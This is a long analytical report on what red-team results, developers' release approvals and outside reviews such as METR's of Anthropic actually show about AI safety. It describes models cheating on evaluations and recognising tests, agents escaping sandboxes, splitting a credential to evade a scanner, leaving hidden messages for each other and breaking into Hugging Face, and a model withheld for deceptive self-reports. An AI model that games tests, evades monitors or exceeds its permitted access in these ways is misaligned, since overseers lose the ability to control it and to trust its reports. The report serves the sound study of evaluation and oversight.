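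Coverage is harder to judge. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that some testers who were short of time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Crowdsourced testers spent only about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, so risks that take longer to explore may have gone untested. Experts usually had more time and freedom, but whoever picked them also influenced which risks they looked at.

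Some dangers fall outside such tests. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that tests before public release do little about the theft of a model. They also do nothing about staff who misuse it, or about a model that misbehaves inside the company before the tests begin.

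The meaning of a clean result also depends on whether the developer asked the team to find faults or to certify the model. A tester who earns a bounty for each fault has a reason to keep looking, while one asked to confirm that the model is ready may stop once the checklist is complete. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people may share less about vulnerabilities if they treat it as one. They also suspect that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while external teams usually lack the power to block one.

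### Anthropic's classifier tests

Two red-team exercises that Anthropic reported in early 2025 show how much a clean result can depend on the conditions. Both tested the company's constitutional classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' messages and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. The red teams looked for a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list.

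*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the closed exercise, in which Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part. The researchers' best estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours on it over two months, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

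Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a week-long public challenge in February, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held over 300,000 chats with the model. For the first five days, nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. If the challenge had ended after five days, it would have found no universal jailbreak.

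| | Closed exercise | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on several kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline |

The two exercises tested different systems. The closed exercise, which produced the clean result, used prototype classifiers that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. By the time of the public challenge, Anthropic had an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the challenge apparently used a system of this kind.

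The public participants also had an easier task than real attackers in some ways. They got feedback from an automated grader, whereas a real attacker might have to try the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in real use it could watch for repeated attempts and fix weaknesses. Real attackers do have more than a week, though.

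Even if the two systems had been equally strong, the results would not conflict. If each hour counts as one trial, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a rate as high as about one every 1,600 hours, and one every 3,700 hours is well below that. This comparison is rough because hours of red-teaming aren't independent trials, but it suggests that the closed exercise was less reassuring than it sounds.

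The result also depended on what Anthropic counted as a failure. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, because he thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. In the closed exercise, nine reports contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that universal jailbreaks matter most because a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon. They also think many high-scoring answers exploited the grading and were less useful than their scores suggest. Both points are reasonable, but a reader told only that no universal jailbreak was found would not learn about the partial successes.

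A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), shows why the testers' expertise matters. Later participants found four universal jailbreaks in a system with the older design. Participants in the bounty programme found none in an intermediate redesign, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is better evidence than a clean result from an untried team, because similar testers had broken earlier versions. It is not conclusive, because the bounty participants had also found no universal jailbreak in the intermediate system before the experts did.

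### Three answers from one evaluation

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR was measuring ability rather than looking for jailbreaks, but red teams face the same difficulties.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. For instance, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

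| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model stayed below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based that conclusion on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but someone who read only that an outside evaluator had found the model below the threshold would probably assume that METR's own measurement had established it.

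OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says that the review was informally understood to be about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

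### When the model knows it is being tested

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. This is a sign of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, that behaviour is little evidence of how it will behave in real use. A model could also hide dangerous abilities by deliberately underperforming.

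More testing may not help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an unsafe model would recognise every test and behave well in all of them. An unsafe model then has at least a 50% chance of a perfect record, however many tests the evaluators run, so a perfect record can at most double the odds that the model is safe. Someone who was 90% confident that the model was safe before testing could be at most about 95% confident afterwards. Kaur argues more generally that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits the total evidence that all the tests can provide.

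METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had caught it and told METR. METR might be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since training could have taught that model to avoid detection.

That makes the results for Astra, a later model, hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to better alignment, but a model that was better at concealing misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that evaluation awareness limits what its tests can show.

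The problem is probably smaller for tests like Anthropic's, where people attack separate filters, than for tests of what a model does when left to itself. Evaluators also don't think this awareness makes all their work useless. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

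### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and regulators come close to "security theater" when they treat red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk. All six exercises they examined found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers proposed or made fixes, but often gave so little detail that outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes were good enough. Feffer and colleagues also surveyed over 100 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming is or who should do it.

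But they still think red-teaming has some use. In every exercise, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, defends red-teaming as a way to attack a whole product like a real adversary would, whereas benchmarks test only the model.

The classifier tests support this defence. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak in the closed exercise was caused by an error in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers, which let the system keep sending text briefly after a classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifiers alone would not have exposed this error. Further attacks on the older design revealed two kinds of weakness, and Anthropic changed the design in response. In the next round, red-teamers found serious flaws about half as often per attempt.

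The criticism and the defence are compatible. Fixing a fault and then releasing the model is often the right decision, so the testing wasn't necessarily a sham just because no developer in the study withheld a model. But because none did, a developer's statement that it red-teamed a model is little evidence of whether it would ever refuse to release one. Red-teaming may do more to make a model safer than to show outsiders that it is safe. A report that describes several faults, the fixes and a second round of attacks can be more reassuring than one that lists no faults, because it shows that the team can find them.

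### What a red team's report should state

"Our red team found no serious issues" leaves out almost everything a reader needs. A more useful statement, with invented details, would be: "Twelve testers, eight of them biologists, spent 900 hours over four weeks attacking the release version with its safeguards on. We counted an answer as a failure if a specialist could use it. We found three failures, and the developer fixed two. We attacked the fixes for another 100 hours without success. We tested only in English."

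Feffer and colleagues suggest that such reports state which version of the model the team attacked, which safeguards were in place, what kind of attacker the team was imitating and what counted as success. They also want reports to say who was on the team, how much time and computing power it had, and what access it had. They recommend naming any important risks the team knowingly left untested, since a reader may otherwise assume the team checked them and found nothing. If the developer changed the model or its safeguards after the test, the report should state that too.

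SecureBio commits to disclosing its funding and conflicts of interest, and to stating whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also reports when it thinks its access was inadequate. OpenAI's handling of its open-weight model gpt-oss offers a precedent for reporting faults and recommendations. Outside reviewers suggested changes to how the company estimated the model's worst-case dangers, and OpenAI published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

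Publishing the details of a successful attack could help real attackers, which is a good reason to withhold them. That reason doesn't apply to the number of hours spent testing, the cost of the exercise or the list of risks that nobody had time to test.

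## How have developers' own approvals turned out?

AI developers have described a few of their approval decisions in enough detail for outsiders to see what the approvers knew, what they missed and what happened next. Most of the well-documented decisions were OpenAI's, and most of them went wrong. In September 2026, however, OpenAI refused to release a model it had planned to launch the next month.

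### A ChatGPT update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem from early usage and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

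OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through before launch. Staff ran automted tests of its abilities and safety. Experienced model designers spent time talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The post names no individual or committee as the approver.

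People often like being flattered, so a sycophantic model was about as likely as a sound one to do well in the trial, and perhaps more likely. Users' approval was therefore poor evidence that the model was sound, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 or even below it. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it thinks this probably contributed to the sycophancy. Because the company looked at the same kind of rating in its A/B tests, the trial was likely to miss a fault that such ratings had probably helped to create.

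The reviewers had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It said it might let volunteers try some models before release.

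### Did the safety board approve GPT-4?

An approval process can also fail if a model reaches users without going through it. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI, under processes dating from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and Microsoft said that several frontier models had already been reviewed.

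In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz raised doubts about how well this had worked. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice, without telling the users or getting clearance from the joint board. The journalists drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

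Press accounts also claim that OpenAI's board of directors heard of safety approvals that the joint board had never given. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays a related claim that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended a meeting and did not mention the test in India. It adds that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

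These claims are disputed, deserve less weight than a company's admission of its own mistake, and don't show that GPT-4 was dangerous in 2022. But they point to a problem that the calculations earlier in this report left out. An outsider who hears that a system was approved usually can't check that anyone approved it.

Suppose the strict approver from those calculations, who passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, works at a company that still announces one in five of the rejected models as approved. The company then announces approval for 92% of safe models and 28% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 3.3, even though the approver is as careful as before.

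### A model that didn't give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Staff began using it in a limited, monitored way, then paused its use after incidents that the usual evaluations had not predicted.

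OpenAI had designed its evaluations for models that work on shorter tasks. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but the new one often kept trying. In one test, staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, while the public instructions for the task were to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could post to GitHub, so a ten-minute test would have missed the weakness.

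The controls had a similar gap. They mostly checked one action at a time, blocking some and asking the user to approve others. That doesn't work well if each step looks harmless and only the sequence is a problem. For instance, when a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later.

OpenAI presents the episode as a success for gradual deployment, and to some extent it was. Because few people had access and the company was monitoring them, it could find the problems, pause the model and fix it before more people used it. But the harm spread outside the company. Although OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, several participants in the public contest had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

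Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

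This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI had reduced the problems it knew about, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the company had designed its fixes around the same incidents. The "low severity" verdict is also debatable. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran.

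### Test environments that staff thought were secure

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026 and said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The same day, its investigators found that other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during tests.

Before developers test dangerous abilities, someone has to decide that the test environment is secure enough. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) says that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. Staff had cut off the models' internet access but let them install software through Artifactory, a package manager that could itself reach the internet. The models got out by combining previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI's testers had apparently shown that the sandbox withstood the attacks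 they had thought of, but this didn't show that it would withstand a model trained to discover new ones.

OpenAI had also assumed that agents working on separate tasks would stay separate, but the agents left each other messages in Artifactory, so one agent's discovery could help many others. Testing whether a single agent could escape would have missed this.

OpenAI had switched off many of its usual protections for these tests. Switching off refusals is normal in a test of ability, but the company could have kept monitoring on, because monitoring need not limit what a model can do. It already monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring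 during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the agents' message board, but those on call decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July, the agents' activity caused Artifactory to fail. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and staff restarted the cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, agents were back online and had a new message board.

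Restarting the tests was also an approval, and the people responsible lacked important evidence. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a security fault and repaired it as one, although someone else at the company had already seen evidence that the models were deliberately getting around their restrictions.

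Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery. By then, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the incident's events between 7 and 13 July. The warnings in May and June fall outside that period, so the public relies mainly on OpenAI's account of how staff handled them. OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident.

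Anthropic had a similar failure. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, with some break-ins as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Those tests were misconfigured, whereas at OpenAI unknown flaws let models out of a sandbox that staff had checked. At both companies, people ran dangerous tests because they mistakenly believed the models could not reach anyone outside. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before deployment.

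OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that give them tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

An incident on 20 September gave an early indication of how the new arrangements work. A model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection was much faster than in July. The stop looks slow compared with the 30-minute rule, but that rule covers only the most severe alerts, and this may not have been one. OpenAI then paused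 other training and testing that gave tools to its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company later resumed training with internet access cut off.

### The model OpenAI refused to release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it confirmed that it had scrapped the release because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" (it was less inclined to give up on hard work) but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

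The Wall Street Journal first reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes carried on without asking permission. It also did worse than the previous version on two unidentified safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

OpenAI's decision to withhold a model in 2026 is good evidence that its process can stop a release. The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful. The decision also suggests that OpenAI had changed since the GPT-4o update. In early 2025, it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but the 2026 decision was based partly on how the model reported its own actions.

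But this refusal was probably easier than some others would be. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it could keep selling a powerful model while it worked on a better one. It was also under heavy scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and Altman had just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. A company might refuse an update in those conditions and still approve a similarly flawed model if a competitor were about to overtake it.

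OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The earlier refusal makes this approval somewhat more credible, because it shows that the approvers don't pass everything. How much more credible depends on whether OpenAI fixed the faults or only got better results on another attempt. The most direct evidence would be the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on, and an explanation of what changed between versions.

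### Why nobody can compute an error rate

These cases don't show that most approvals fail. Sound approvals rarely leave a public record beyond the system card, because they give journalists and investigators nothing to write about, whereas failures leave one if someone notices them. OpenAI appears in most of these cases partly because it has published long accounts of its mistakes. A developer that published nothing would look better in this comparison, even if its approvals were worse.

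The total number of decisions is seldom public. OpenAI's post about sycophancy gives a partial count of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, released in about a year. If the April update was one of the five, OpenAI withdrew one in five. With so few updates, the long-run withdrawal rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 70% (the 95% confidence interval). The count also leaves out any versions that OpenAI rejected before release, and the other four updates may have had unnoticed faults.

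Refusals are even harder to count. Most of the public examples are delays. In 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years. Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that this followed an earlier delay. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and began releasing the model in September.

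There may have been many more refusals, since outsiders probably won't find out if a developer abandons a model it never announced. The public record can therefore leave out good decisions as well as bad ones.

Outsiders need the number of refusals to know how strict an approver is. Suppose two developers have the same public record of five failures, all from unsafe models they approved. The first had also refused 45 unsafe models, and the second only five, so the first approves 10% of unsafe models and the second approves 50%. If both approve 90% of safe models, the likelihood ratio of an approval is 9 for the first and 1.8 for the second. An outsider who starts out 90% confident that a model is safe should become 98.8% confident after an approval from the first developer, but only 94.2% confident after one from the second.

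Even a full list of the models that developers refused to approve wouldn't show whether those refusals were right, because nobody finds out what a refused model would have done. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused serious trouble, or it might have been only a little worse to use than its predecessor. Bank lenders have the same difficulty judging whether they were right to reject an applicant, because they see repayments only from the people they accepted.

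Delays in discovering faults also distort the record. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within days, but its models had been using Artifactory to communicate for about two months before the company understood what was happening. The claims about GPT-4 in India concern events in 2022, and journalists were still investigating them in 2026. Some of this year's approvals that now look sound may seem mistaken by 2029.

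Expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. These cases are not enough to conclude that developers should stop whenever someone has misgivings, because people look for earlier warnings mainly after something has gone wrong. If testers feel that every new model is "slightly off", the same remark before the April update carried little information. Measuring how well such warnings predict failure would require knowing how often staff raised them before releases that went well.

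### What records would be needed

A developer could make its error rate measurable without publishing much confidential information. It would need to log every request for approval, including those for minor updates, internal deployments and restarting a test after a problem. The log would record which version the approvers considered, who decided, and whether they approved, refused or delayed it or attached conditions. It would also link repeated requests for the same model, so that a model approved once in five attempts did not look like one approved on its first. If a refused model was confidential, the developer could still publish the total number of refusals.

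The log would need to record objections before anyone knew the outcome. At OpenAI, this could include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and whether the chief executive followed it. Outsiders could then compare approvals that drew objections with those that didn't.

Someone would then have to follow up every approved model in the same way, for the same length of time and with a definition of failure chosen in advance. Otherwise, a developer could look more reliable by investigating less. The follow-up would cover withdrawals, incidents and near misses, such as a dangerous action that a monitor blocked or a command that happened to time out.

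For refused models, further testing would be the closest substitute for real-world outcomes. An independent evaluator could test a random sample of approved and refused models without knowing which were which. This would show whether the approved models were safer than the refused ones, but only to the extent that the evaluator's tests could measure safety.

Even records like these would be of little help in estimating how often approvals lead to catastrophe. By the rule of three, 50 approvals without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a rate of one catastrophe per 17 approvals. Near misses are more frequent, so a developer could learn from them sooner if its staff recognised and recorded them.

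## Do outside reviewers reach the developer's conclusions?

Nobody can calculate how often developers approve unsafe models, but outsiders can examine some of the same evidence and see whether they agree. The fullest record of such outside review is for Anthropic, which gave METR access to unpublished material several times between August 2025 and October 2026. In four published reviews, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but it was less satisfied with the evidence, and in one case it thought the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion.

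| METR's review | Conclusion it accepted | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | The models might hide misaligned reasoning more easily than Anthropic thought |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The model might have recognised the tests of its behaviour |
| May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
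| November 2026 | Low catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 | The models might already have crossed a warning threshold |

### Two months of questions about Opus 4

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Anthropic's models might sabotage its work or escape its control. They concluded there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of its successors.

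Their case rested on three claims: that Claude Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an earlier threshold for autonomy. Anthropic staff also answered follow-up questions in writing and on calls.

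METR's most unusual tool was an "assurance checklist". This was a list of assumptions that METR would have to make in order to accept Anthropic's argument. For each one, the company had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. For example:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its measured abilities in autonomy or AI research.
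- Nobody at Anthropic had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, at any point in training.
- The model had no surprising features, such as a new way of learning while in use, that METR didn't know about.
- With the access it had, METR could get roughly as much out of the model as Anthropic's own staff could.

A checklist like this can't show that the answers are true, but it makes a false answer harder to excuse. A developer that failed to mention a secret training method could call it an oversight, but not if it had confirmed in writing that no such method existed. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object.

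Anthropic first stated that it had put only negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. If a developer rewards or penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, and people who monitor the reasoning may wrongly think they are seeing all of it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company.

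Insiders know more than outsiders, but their knowledge is spread over many people. The staff who wrote the report apparently didn't know everything the staff who trained the model had done. METR had far less access but found the problem because it asked a specific question and didn't accept a general answer.

METR wanted to verify the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was not substantially different. A single interview could easily miss a problem that only a few people knew about. If one in ten relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, an interview with one chosen at random would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and ten interviews would have about a 65% chance.

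Anthropic also changed the report in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic addressed many of these, and the published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR called an issue significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without changing the overall conclusion.

METR agreed with a report that Anthropic had revised through several rounds of METR's criticism, so the agreement shows less about how reliable Anthropic's first drafts are. The revisions are good for a reader who only wants to know whether Opus 4 was dangerous. But the 23 issues in the earlier version are more relevant than the 12 in the final one to how far a reader should trust the next Anthropic report that no outsider has reviewed.

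One remaining disagreement was over Anthropic's second claim, that Opus 4 would need to write down its reasoning to carry out a complicated deception. METR replied that a model might not need explicit reasoning to keep quiet about misaligned goals or to recognise that it was being tested, because training could make both close to instinctive. METR still thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The second reason will no longer apply as models become more capable.

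When METR published the review, it also acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its own review practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the process. The review is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not made an honest mistake large enough to matter, but much weaker evidence against deliberate deception.

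### Opus 4.6 and the comfort of hindsight

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Besides reading Anthropic's unredacted report, METR used more evidence of its own this time: its measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from several evaluations it had not yet released.

It was also more critical. METR mainly worried that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and behaved better in them than it otherwise would. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It also thought several of the report's smaller claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

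METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. It was sensible to use this evidence, but nobody could have had it when Anthropic approved the release. METR's agreement in March therefore doesn't show that an equally careful outside reviewer would have agreed in early February.

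How much the weeks without a visible incident should have raised confidence in the model's safety depends on the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of dangerous models would cause a visible incident within a few weeks and that no safe model would. Someone who was 90% confident that a model was safe would then be about 93% confident after a few weeks without an incident. Those weeks should raise confidence even less if the worry is that a model might wait for a better opportunity. They are more useful as evidence about what a model can do, since millions of users have many chances to discover an ability that its developer's tests missed.

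METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report, the one it received in February and a March revision, and it recommends that people read the first. This fixes a weakness of the 2025 exercise, because readers can see what an outsider thought of the developer's case before the developer improved it. METR also found the report's five redactions acceptable and suggested a more accurate label for one.

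### A survey of 16 employees

The clearest gap between a conclusion and its evidence came in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that a model could automate research, which might bring powerful and risky technology much sooner than society could prepare for it. Anthropic had concluded in February that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

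Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands that kind of research best. It then argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its automated tests were not enough to show this, because Opus 4.6 already did too well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees had to choose this answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous vote that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even though a 40% chance would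 not support a claim of very low risk.

Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR found two problems with this follow-up. First, employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Second, even without any pressure, it is a problem to follow up only one kind of answer. Some of the other 11 employees may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them to reconsider, so the procedure could correct only mistakes that made the model look too capable.

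Second, one of the five never gave a direct answer to the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different, and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. The error changes the result very little, but a reader of the published report could not have found it, and it favored Anthropic's conclusion.

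The wording may have tilted the answers too. At the start of the survey, staff read that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher level of capability "out or in". In the key table, they answered questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An undecided employee could take this as a hint about which answer the company expected. METR also doubted the accuracy of answers even from staff who were trying to be objective, because it had found in earlier randomised trials of programmers that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

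METR also disagreed with part of the argument. Anthropic had treated the risk as low because Opus 4.6 was nowhere near doing all the work of AI research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without doing all that work. For instance, AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only decided what to study. The results of a survey about replacing researchers could therefore be reassuring even if research was already speeding up.

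METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the fact that, months after the release, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. Anthropic also shared some evidence privately, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

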